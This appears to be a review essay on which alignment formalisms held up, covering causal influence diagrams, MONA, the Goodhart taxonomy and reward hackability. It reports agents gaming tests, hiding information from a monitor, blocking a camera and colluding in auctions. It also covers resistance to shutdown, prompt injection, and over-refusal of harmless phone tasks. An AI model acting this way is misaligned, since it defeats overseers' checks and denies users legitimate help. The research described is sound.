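# Alignment formalisms that held up and what distinguished them

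## What is an alignment formalism, and when has one held up?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden et al. (2023) call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. This definition doesn't specify how to check whether a system is aligned. An alignment formalism is a mathematical definition, model or theorem meant to state precisely when a system does what its designers intend.

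Formal work of this kind began in the 2000s. Burden et al. recount how researchers then turned from speculation about thinking machines to decision theory (the mathematics of choice under uncertainty) and Bayesian probability. They modelled an AI system as a rational agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility. After 2014, as deep learning advanced quickly, experiments on real systems made up a growing share of the field's work.

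One early example is a result by Soares and colleagues about shutting down an agent. Suppose an agent earns 10 units of utility for finishing its task, and its designers must decide how much it earns if they press a shut-down button and it complies. If they choose 0, shut-down loses the agent 10 units, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If they choose 20, it has a reason to provoke them into pressing it. If they choose exactly 10, the agent is indifferent to shut-down but can have a reason to gamble. Suppose a gamble yields 50 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so that it is worth 5 on its own. An agent that can force its own shut-down whenever the gamble fails expects 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, more than the 10 it would get by working safely. The numbers are illustrative, but Burden et al. describe the same three cases: resistance, manipulation and reckless risk-taking.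 The formal version also makes explicit its main assumption, that the agent maximizes expected utility. Burden et al. point out that humans do not obviously do so, and they leave open whether very capable AI systems would.

### Policies, rewards and distance

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its outputs or actions. The rule may be random. A language model can give two different answers to the same question, and its policy is the probability of each possible answer. The probability of output y is written π(y). The base policy, π₀, is the policy before a given round of optimization, and researchers measure how far the system has moved from it. For a chat assistant, the base policy is usually a language model that has already learned to predict human text.

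A reward is a number that scores an output or an action, and optimization shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. Nobody can write down the score that designers care about, so researchers distinguish the gold reward, which represents what people want, from the proxy reward, which is the measurable score used in training. Burden et al. see this as the underlying problem with present methods, because developers know how to train systems to pursue proxies but not what people actually want. In one of their examples, a system is trained to maximize a company's profit. Once it is capable enough, it can earn more reward by tampering with the accounts in ways auditors cannot detect than by running the business well.

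Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model into an assistant, contains this split. People read pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Usually, the predicted probability that a person prefers output a to output b is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the reward model's score, so an output that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. Those scores are the proxy. The choices the same people would make with unlimited time to check every claim are closer to gold, but no step in RLHF measures them.

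How far has training moved the policy? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probability for each output and averages it under the new policy:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Suppose a policy has two possible outputs, each with probability 0.5, and training raises one to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If training made one output certain, the divergence would be ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The order of the two policies matters, so moving back from 0.9/0.1 to 0.5/0.5 gives a different divergence, 0.51 nats. Divergences add over independent choices, so ten shifts from 0.5/0.5 to 0.9/0.1 total 3.7 nats. If the new policy uses an output to which the base policy gave zero probability,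 the divergence is infinite.

Developers often subtract a KL penalty, which is a multiple of this quantity, from the reward during training. If the first output earns a proxy reward of 1 and the second earns 0, the shift to 0.9 raises the expected reward by 0.4, and with a multiplier of 1 the penalty is 0.37. The divergence doesn't measure whether the shift was good, so it would still be 0.37 nats if the output that rises to 0.9 were the harmful one.

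### The formalisms in question

Several of the tools concern optimizing a system against an imperfect measure. Causal influence diagrams are causal graphs with marked decision and utility nodes, which researchers use to identify what an agent has an incentive to influence. The Goodhart taxonomy classifies the ways a proxy diverges from the goal behind it under optimization pressure. Overoptimization curves plot gold reward against distance from the base policy to show where gold reward starts to fall as proxy reward keeps rising. A quantilizer is a policy that samples from the best-scoring fraction q of the base policy's actions instead of always choosing the top-scoring one.

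Other formalisms start from the reasoning of the system itself. Research on tiling agents, which build successor agents, ran into the Löbian obstacle, which is that an agent cannot in general prove that a successor using the same proof system is trustworthy. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit. Both topics belong to idealized agent theory, the study of how a perfectly rational or otherwise ideal agent would reason or act. Debate is a method of oversight in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Its theory concerns which questions such a judge can settle correctly.

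### Four tests

A formalism must be correct to hold up, but correctness isn't enough. The shut-down argument, for example, would be valid for an agent with those utilities even if nobody ever built one. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Rohin Shah observed that alignment papers often make technical claims that nobody contests, while people disagree a great deal about whether the work makes progress on alignment. Four tests address that disagreement more directly.

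The plainest sign that a formalism has held up is use by people other than the original authors. A follow-up by a co-author is weak evidence, because it shows only that the co-author is still interested. Citations are a poor measure of outside use, since a paper may cite a formalism in its introduction out of habit, or because reviewers expect it, without using it. A better test is whether a definition, experiment or proof in the later work would fail if the formalism were removed. Citation counts can also understate outside use, because much alignment research appears on forums and never reaches a journal. A commenter in the same 2023 discussion attributed this partly to slow venues, where a four-month turnaround is considered good, and to a shortage of reviewers who know the subject.

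A formalism can also change practice, as when it leads developers to alter a training method or evaluators to redesign a test, or when a safety argument relies on it at a step that would fail without it. But a formula from an alignment paper can turn up in a training objective without having come from the paper. Penalizing a system for straying from a reference distribution, for example, is a fairly natural idea, and engineers may adopt it for their own reasons, such as keeping training stable. Dates, citations and the engineers' own accounts sometimes show whether the paper influenced them. If two groups reached the same formula independently from different starting points, that is some evidence that it fits the problem, though not that the paper influenced practice.

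Another test is prediction. A formalism passes if it implied a measurable result, somebody measured it, and the result could have come out otherwise. A curve fitted to existing data passes only once it gives the right answer for a new model or dataset. Confirmation in a toy environment may not carry over to a large system. A theory of reasoners with unlimited computing power implies very little that anyone can measure on an existing system, so it can go decades without a failed prediction, which is not evidence in its favour.

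The remaining test is whether the formalism survived a counterexample with its core intact. The informal case for existential risk from AI illustrates this. Until 2014 it rested partly on the premise that AI capabilities would jump suddenly. Paul Christiano argued that slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first, and other writers then described how gradual progress could also end in humans losing control. Burden et al. conclude that the argument never needed the premise. That may be a sign of strength or of looseness, because an argument that can lose any premise and still stand may no longer exclude anything. For a formalism, the way to tell is to check what the revised version still rules out, and if it rules out nothing, its core has not survived.

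Age distorts all of this, because outsiders have had fourteen years to adopt or break a tool from 2012 but only about one year for a tool from 2025. It is fairer to compare tools at equal ages, for instance by what each had achieved two years after publication. Choosing formalisms whose fate is already known adds another bias.

### What hindsight reviews have used as a standard

The most regular published attempt to judge older alignment work is the Annual Review on LessWrong, the forum where much of that work first appeared. LessWrong describes it as something like the site's peer review process, deliberately delayed so that early enthusiasm can fade and flaws can surface. Each winter, members nominate, review and vote on posts that are one to two years old. *The LessWrong 2018 Review* (Raemon, 2019) launched the project as a search for posts that had stood up over time. The review was to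 end with a vote on which posts seemed useful in retrospect and which seemed "epistemically sound".

The standard has since become more concrete. Raemon asked reviewers in *Last Week of the Discussion Phase* (January 2025) whether a post made accurate claims and how they knew, whether it contained a subclaim they could test, and what follow-up work they wanted to see. Raemon also asked authors reviewing their own posts to explain what they had changed their minds about, and how concretely they or others had used or built on the post. Under the heading *Are we full of bullshit?*, RobertM (2025) told voters to reward an "important intellectual contribution" and ranked the evidence for one, from bare praise as the least helpful to a reviewer who has sent the post to about seven people and can name what it helped them understand as the most helpful.

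These questions overlap with three of the four tests: use, checkable claims and revision. They barely cover the fourth, the effect on training methods or evaluations. Reviewers instead report how a post affected their own thinking and actions, which is easier to know but much weaker evidence. The voters also belong to the forum that produced the posts, so a high score is only partly an outside judgment.

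The votes are noisy. *2018 Review* reports that in the first round, 59 of 430 eligible members voted on 75 posts, with a median of 17 voters per post. A shift of 10 to 15 points, which two or three people with moderate opinions could produce, was enough to move a post about ten places. Participation has grown since. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, from February 2026, lists 363 voters and 94 reviewers. Members wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, and 196 of them reached the end of the process with a review and a positive total. Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them (1 point for strength 1, 10 for strength 4, 45 for strength 9), so nobody can give top marks to more than eleven posts without the system scaling the votes down.

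A commenter who compared the 2018 results with the posts' original popularity scores found a correlation of only 0.36, or 0.43 without one outlier, so hindsight did at least differ from first impressions. But one or two years is a short time in which to judge a mathematical research programme. "Embedded Agents", Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, came first in the vote. Demski's "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated", on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, was the only one of the 75 posts to receive no negative votes. Both are idealized agent theory. The ranking shows that forum members valued such work in January 2020, but it doesn't show whether anyone went on to build with it.

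One commenter on the 2025 launch objected that the review starts from nominations of good posts, so it is poorly suited to discovering that a celebrated post was wrong. The commenter compared this to a mistake people make in the Wason selection task, a psychology experiment in which subjects who must test a rule look for cases that fit it and neglect cases that could break it. Someone replied that anyone can find the fads by removing the review's results from the list of popular posts. That works for posts that readers have quietly dropped, but would miss an error that everyone still believes. Another commenter noticed that a critical review of a post nobody had yet reviewed would qualify that post for the final vote, which gives critics a reason to stay silent.

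Shah doubted that forum reviewers would engage with technical details. He expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth pursuing, and not to catch errors the authors had missed. Forum reviews also did not always focus on alignment. A note added to *Good posts you might want to nominate in the 2018 Review* said that alignment posts without lessons for human rationality did not need to go through that process, and that the organizers would probably find another way to review them. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret set out to review posts on LessWrong's more technical sister site to learn what peer review for alignment might look like.

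The reviews' rankings are less useful than what the reviews prompt authors to write. In December 2020, for example, Alex Turner published a rewrite, made for the review, of a post on a formal result about power-seeking in Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice. Dated records of revision like this are otherwise hard to find. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, ran a review in 2021 that covered a longer period, its first decade of posts. Its organizers wanted to know which ideas had "held up and influenced action". That standard is close to the first two tests here, but they applied it to the whole movement's writing, not to mathematics in particular.

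### Four outcomes

The tests place each formalism in one of four categories. A formalism is "in use" if people outside the original group currently rely on it in roughly its first form. It is "in use after revision" if they rely on a version revised to meet an objection, in which the original definition or central claim is still recognizable.

A formalism is absorbed under another name if practitioners use the same mathematics, or a close relative, without describing it in the formalism's terms. Each use of this label needs an argument, because two formulas can look alike but guarantee different things. The label also doesn't imply influence, since the practitioners may have learned the idea from the alignment literature and renamed it, or may never have heard of that literature.

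A formalism is dormant if few people beyond its original circle have relied on it in recent work. "Dormant" here refers to activity as of late 2026, not to the quality of the mathematics. Dormant ideas can come back when conditions change. For example, neural networks were already decades old in 2012, when, according to Burden et al., better hardware allowed researchers to make them large and deep.

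## What do causal influence diagrams show about a training setup?

A causal influence diagram shows what an AI system can observe, what its choice affects and which effects count towards its score. From this, researchers can often tell what the system has an incentive to influence without knowing any probabilities.

The diagrams have three types of node. Decision nodes are rectangles and represent choices the system makes. Utility nodes are diamonds and represent quantities that add to its score. Chance nodes represent everything else, such as a user's opinions or the weather. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into a decision node means the system observes that variable before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

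*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Ryan Carey's 2024 doctoral thesis at Oxford, traces causal influence diagrams to decision analysis, where Ronald Howard and others developed influence diagrams from the 1970s to help people make good decisions. Those diagrams specified the effects of choosing a policy, but not the effects of directly changing another variable. In 2002 Philip Dawid proposed combining them with Judea Pearl's causal models, in which one can set a variable and calculate the consequences. Tom Everitt and co-authors began applying the combination to the incentives of AI systems in 2019. In 2021 Everitt, Carey and three colleagues published the definitions that most later work starts from.

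### Three kinds of incentive

Value of information, a concept from decision analysis, is how much an observation raises the best expected utility a decision-maker can reach. In Carey's example, a player earns 1 for guessing which way up a fair coin has landed. Seeing the coin raises the player's expected earnings from 0.5 to 1, so the observation is worth 0.5. Sometimes the graph alone proves that observing a variable has no value, for instance when the variable's only connection to utility runs through the decision itself.

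A variable has a response incentive if it affects the decision under every optimal policy. Carey illustrates this with an invented example in which a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, school affects education, and education affects the grade, but gender does not. To find response incentives, one deletes the arrows from observations that carry no useful information (here, gender) and then looks for a directed path, a chain of arrows pointing forwards, from the variable to the decision. The path from race through school to the prediction remains, so an optimal predictor can have an incentive to treat applicants differently by race, even though it never observes race. If the university withholds the name of the school, that incentive disappears. In other settings designers want a response incentive, because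 an instruction to shut down should change what the system does.

An instrumental control incentive is an agent's reason to influence a variable because doing so raises its utility. To define it formally, suppose the agent follows an optimal policy. Keep its decision as it is, but give the variable W the value it would have had under some other decision, d. There is an instrumental control incentive on W if, for every optimal policy, this change alters the expected utility:

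E[U, with W as d would have made it] ≠ E[U]

An incentive to control W is possible only if the graph has a directed path from the decision, through W, to a utility node. Without such a path, the decision cannot affect the score through W, so the two expectations in the definition are equal. If there is a path, we can always choose probabilities and utilities that produce an incentive, for example by making each variable on the path copy the one before it, but those in the actual setup may not.

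### A recommender that can change its users

Carey applies the criterion to a system that chooses posts for a user and scores a point for each click. The designers want it to match the user's interests, but not to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and both affect clicks. A directed path therefore runs from the decision through the later opinions to utility, so an instrumental control incentive on those opinions is possible. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, and the system would score higher if it could set them. But no directed path runs from the decision to the original opinions, so an instrumental control incentive on them is impossible.

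Some invented numbers show how the definition works. Suppose neutral posts leave the user calm and polarising posts make the user agitated. Agitated users click more on everything, although polarising posts are slightly less appealing in themselves:

| Clicks | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral posts | 7 | 12 |
| Polarising posts | 5 | 10 |

The system can reach only two of the four cells. Neutral posts with a calm user earn 7, and polarising posts with an agitated user earn 10, so it picks polarising posts. If the user's opinions had been those that neutral posts produce, polarising posts would have earned 5. Because 5 differs from 10, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

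One remedy is to reward the system for the clicks the user would have made if their opinions had stayed calm. Neutral posts then score 7 and polarising posts 5, so the system no longer has an incentive to agitate the user. Sebastian Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalised this in a 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, which exclude any gain that comes through a chosen variable. According to Carey, the paper showed that a range of earlier safety proposals fit this description, and in a toy model its method reduced the rate at which a recommender changed its users' preferences.

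The remedy has two weaknesses. First, nobody can observe the clicks that a user would have given with different opinions, though Carroll and co-authors showed in 2022 that these clicks can be estimated under certain assumptions by inferring opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour. Second, a path-specific objective doesn't prevent side effects. If calm users were more likely to click on polarising posts, the system would still choose those posts and agitate people, even with no incentive to agitate them. Carey calls this broader tendency an impact incentive. When designers want opinions to stay the same, whatever the cause, he recommends penalising the change itself.

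### MONA: removing the incentive to plan a reward hack

The strongest evidence that the criterion can be relevant to a real training method comes from Google DeepMind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. It focuses on multi-step hacks, where an early action sets up a later one and neither would succeed alone. An overseer may not recognize such a plan, and a penalty works only if the overseer notices the bad behaviour.

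Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. In an episode of three steps, with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards, training adjusts the first action to increase

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It adjusts the first action to increase only

I₁ + A₁

where I₁ is the immediate reward and A₁ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but its foresight has to come from the overseer's judgment and not from trial and error over whole episodes.

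Farquhar and colleagues drew causal influence diagrams for ordinary reinforcement learning and for MONA. In both, the action a₁ leads to the state s₁, which leads to s₂ and then s₃. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every state leads to a reward and every reward is a utility node, so a path runs from a₁ through all three states to r₃. In MONA, the only utility nodes for a₁ are I₁ and A₁, and both depend on s₁ alone. Theorem 3.1 follows from the path criterion. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent taking a₁ has an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas with MONA it has one only on s₁, I₁ and A₁. The agent therefore still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval, A₁, for instance by making a bad action look promising.

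Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests and trivial tests are both correct and earn the same score, but the program passes 70% of the thorough tests and 100% of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the extra 0.3 to the test-writing step and so reinforces trivial tests, whereas MONA gives that step no credit for the program's later score.

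The numbers there are invented, but Farquhar and colleagues trained agents on this task, using Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to improve it. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained the ordinary way was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent submitted a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more of the reward used in training, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests that the agents never saw.

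Their second task tested for hidden communication. An agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without using nationality is 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3). Ordinary agents exceeded that ceiling, and MONA agents roughly reached it. Both kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 out of a possible 1.

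The ordinary agents had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. They wrote a fairly neutral summary for a Welsh applicant with income barely above expenses, but emphasized the risk for an English applicant with identical finances. When the researchers swapped only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agents' reward fell sharply and the MONA agents' reward did not change. The monitor seems to have had little to do with the ordinary agents' behavior. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone.

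Language models were too expensive to train on long episodes, so the team also used a small grid world. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Agents that optimized over long horizons learned to do this, and MONA agents did not. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and it learned the intended behaviour, so MONA did more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

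The diagram also implies when the method should fail. If the overseer calculates A₁ by observing what actually happens, those events become nodes on a path from a₁ to utility, and the incentive to influence them returns. The team tried this on the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using its score as approval for the summary. The tone of the summaries again varied with nationality. A formalism needs checked predictions like this one, although the team presented the result as a warning about how to design approval, not as a test of the diagrams.

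In another of their experiments, an auction game, ordinary reinforcement learning gave two agents an incentive to take turns winning at very low prices, which would have earned them more over a whole episode. They sometimes tried this during training, once by hiding their price limits in the size of their opening bids, but they always went back to ordinary bidding. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the training setup. The result is consistent with the path criterion, which implies only that the behaviour is possible, but it shows that the presence of a path is a poor guide to what training will produce.

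#### What MONA costs, and the advice not to use it yet

MONA agents earn less of the training reward, almost by definition. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a brilliant move that experts first took for a blunder, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. They prove that MONA would be optimal if the approval were perfect. They also prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how well that expert would do from each state, but neither result helps much when the overseer is confused.

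The safety guarantee is also limited. A short-sighted agent can arrive by chance at a plan that pays off later. MONA also does not prevent one-step hacks, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers and looks them up, or remove habits the model already had. Richard Ngo had objected to short-sighted training in 2020, arguing that a model can learn to pursue long-term aims of its own even if training never rewards them. The MONA paper accepts that a model with such a "character" might still pursue such aims.

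For these reasons the paper states that "we do not recommend that today's systems be trained with MONA". It favors closer monitoring while hacks are still detectable and the stakes are low, and proposes MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer check. That advice dates from 2025, and both conditions would need to be rechecked for any later system. Under this advice, the best-developed application of the diagrams has had no recommended use in a deployed model.

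In the MONA paper, the diagrams add a theorem (Theorem 3.1) that lists exactly what the agent still has a reason to influence, including the overseer. The paper explains informally why short-sighted training helps before it draws any diagram, and its experiments don't depend on the theorem. The idea of rewarding an agent with an overseer's approval goes back at least to a 2014 essay by Paul Christiano. MONA also isn't a fully independent use of the diagrams, because Farquhar had worked with Carey and Everitt on path-specific objectives, and the paper acknowledges Everitt for discussions about the diagrams.

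### Intention tests and prompts

Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors used causal models in 2024 to define intention. By their definition, an agent intends an effect if it would have chosen differently had that effect been certain to happen anyway. In the table of clicks, suppose the user will end up agitated whatever the system does. Neutral posts now get 12 clicks, more than the 10 from polarising posts, so the system would switch to neutral posts, which means it originally intended to agitate the user. Carey proves that the path criterion for intention is the same as the one for instrumental control incentives, but intention depends on the agent's beliefs about the world, while the incentive depends on the world itself. Ward and co-authors also devised a behavioural version and applied it to large language models, for which nobody can write down a utility function.

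*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model draws a causal influence diagram of its own task, with utility nodes for helpfulness and for risks such as a privacy violation. The software adds the diagram to the prompt as text before each action, and the model can revise it as it learns more. The paper compares this method with existing safety prompts on three benchmarks. With GPT-4o, the agent refused 80% of risky tasks on a phone, 54 percentage points more than with the existing prompt. It refused to run or write harmful code in 47% of cases, up from 31%, and refused 87% of openly harmful requests, a gain of 13 points. It also resisted seven of ten attacks that hid instructions in messages or posts, up from one.

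But each action cost about three times as much, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost up to 14% of their success rate on harmless phone tasks, mostly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. Most of the improvement on the phone tasks came from revising the diagram, since an agent that kept its first diagram refused only 37% of the risky tasks.

It's hard to credit the formalism with these results. The software checks that a diagram has no loops or disconnected parts, but not that its arrows are correct, and the method never applies an incentive criterion. The comparison did not include safety prompts with extra model calls to write and revise a plain list of consequences, so the additional deliberation may explain much of the gain. When attackers hid instructions in what the agent read, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added false nodes to their diagrams. The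 study shows that people outside the original group have taken up the vocabulary and the software, a library called PyCID written by Everitt, Carey and others, but it is weak evidence for the theorems.

### Why there have been few practical uses

In 2024, Carey called his own programme a success at organizing safety problems that people had previously discussed separately, such as reward tampering and the manipulation of users. He called it a partial success at turning the concepts into specifications for real systems, and asked why only a handful of follow-up projects had used them in experiments.

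His main answer is that designers have to know the causal graph. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, a designer needs either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or data on how preferences develop without it. Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that performs well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure, so designers might hope to extract the graph from the agent. Carey doubts that this helps much yet, because real systems cannot cope with every possible change and whatever causal knowledge they have may be spread over millions of weights.

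Ordinary data may not determine the graph either. In Carey's example, a decision D sets a variable W equal to D. The utility is W + D in one world and 2D in another. Every policy produces the same outcomes in both worlds, but the agent has an incentive to control W only in the first. To tell the worlds apart, someone has to change W without changing D and see whether the utility changes.

MONA largely avoids this problem. Developers can apply Theorem 3.1 without knowing how the environment works, because only the arrows from states to rewards matter, and they decide which rewards count towards which action when they write the training code. They still have to be right about what the approval depends on. Carey makes a related point about Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The future state lies on the path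 to reward if the diagram treats the whole learning process as the agent, but if it treats only the final choice of action as the agent, the future state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears, although nothing physical has changed. A MONA diagram can mislead in the same way if the overseer bases approval on the actual final reward. The node would still be labelled "approval", but training would be equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

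The criteria also cannot measure how strong an incentive is. If agitation in the recommender example added a hundredth of a click instead of five clicks, the diagram would be identical and the incentive on opinions would still exist by the definition. But polarising posts would get 5.01 clicks against 7 for neutral ones, so the system would not choose them. Carey found in his work on shutdown that safety often depends on exactly how one variable responds to another. He advises researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.

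The strength of an incentive is hard to measure because the definitions compare worlds that cannot both happen, such as the same user with and without the same change of opinion. For impact incentives, Carey suggests partly getting around this by using KL divergence to compare a variable's distribution under one policy with its distribution under another. Ordinary experiments can supply both distributions. Swapping nationalities in the MONA loan task gives a similar measurement, since the drop in reward indicates how heavily a trained agent relied on nationality. The researchers could make that swap because they had generated the applications from a template, with a slot for nationality that they could change without altering anything else.

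## What does the Goodhart taxonomy explain?

A causal influence diagram can show that a system has an incentive to influence its score, but not how that score diverges from what people want once a system optimizes it. Researchers usually discuss that problem as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The better-known version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from colonial Hanoi, where the French paid a bounty for rat tails, and catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

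In a December 2017 forum post, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. He and David Manheim expanded on this in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which gives a simple model for most of the mechanisms and divides several of them into subtypes.

### The four modes

**Regressional Goodhart** is the effect of ordinary error. Someone who picks whatever scores highest on a proxy selects for the goal and also for the proxy's error. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy as M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is normally distributed noise. Suppose G and X are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an option scores 3. G and X have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the score, and the expected goal value is 1.5. The general formula is:

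E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

If the noise had a standard deviation of 2, the same score would imply an expected goal value of only 0.6. Even in the first case, the chance that an option scoring 3 is really worth 3 or more is under 2%. Picking the highest score is still the right choice, though, because expected value rises with the score, reaching 2 for an option that scores 4.

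*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, describes this mode as the easiest to beat, with the instruction "just use Bayes". Doing so corrects the estimate, but it changes the choice only if some options have noisier scores than others. For example, an option that scores 2.5 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 has an expected value of 2, which is higher than the expected value of 1.5 for the option that scored 3.

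**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimization pushes a system into conditions unlike those in which people saw the proxy work. Sometimes the proxy was only an approximation. Suppose the goal is x − x²/20 and the proxy is x. For x between 0 and 2 they differ by at most 0.2, so the curve is easy to miss. But the goal peaks at 5 when x is 10, returns to zero at 20 and is −15 at 30, while the proxy keeps rising. In other cases, the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which follows one pattern up to the top of the atmospheric boundary layer and another above it. The obvious remedy is to limit how far the optimization goes, as a quantilizer does.

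**Causal Goodhart** requires an intervention. Grades track learning, but a teacher who alters the grades does not make anyone learn more. The failure disappears if people only select, because students with high unaltered grades still tend to have learned more. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton describe a language-model version in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better.

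**Adversarial Goodhart** involves another party with aims of its own. Sometimes the incentive creates the behaviour, as the bounty did with the Hanoi rat catchers. In other cases, the other party already has a different goal and arranges the options so that someone else's selection serves it. Suppose a hospital buys whichever device does best in a short test. A supplier who knows this can submit only profitable devices that do better in the test than in use. The hospital then unknowingly selects for the supplier's profit.

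### Which mode were OpenAI's goblins?

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces part of the habit to training for "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality, during which the company unknowingly gave especially high rewards to creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as everything else. The habit then spread to other modes through a feedback loop in which developers reused some of the models' outputs as training examples.

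The best label is probably causal. A playful style plausibly produces both answers that people enjoy and the occasional goblin. The reward favoured the goblin, so the policy learned to add goblins directly, much as a policy might learn to pad its answers. But if creature metaphors were never correlated with better answers, the reward contained an error and the case is regressional. It also looks partly extremal, since OpenAI found a single goblin harmless or even charming, and the trouble came as goblins multiplied. Only the adversarial label clearly doesn't fit, because no other party was exploiting the reward.

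The causal label does suggest a useful check: score the same answer with and without the goblin. If the version with the goblin scores higher, the reward favors the goblin itself, and developers can add training comparisons in which the metaphor varies but the quality doesn't. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took a blunter approach, switching off the personality in March 2026 and removing the faulty reward. That repair would have been sensible under any of the three labels. It was harder to find which of many small incentives was responsible, and the taxonomy doesn't help with that.

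### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

The four modes describe how proxies fail but give no general condition under which one is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for such a condition. They call a proxy reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected gold reward:

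J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_gold(π) > J_gold(π′)

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner, and the total is the gold reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, gold 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, gold 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot's plan doesn't leave cleaning any room to chance. No change of plan can then raise the proxy and lower the gold reward.

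Letting the robot act at random can make a proxy hackable. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, for a proxy reward of 0.9 and a gold reward of 1.9. Another always cleans only the attic and scores 1 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the gold reward by 0.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the gold reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Restricting the system to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. Useful unhackable proxies are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite, and a language model that can shift its probabilities continuously has infinitely many policies.

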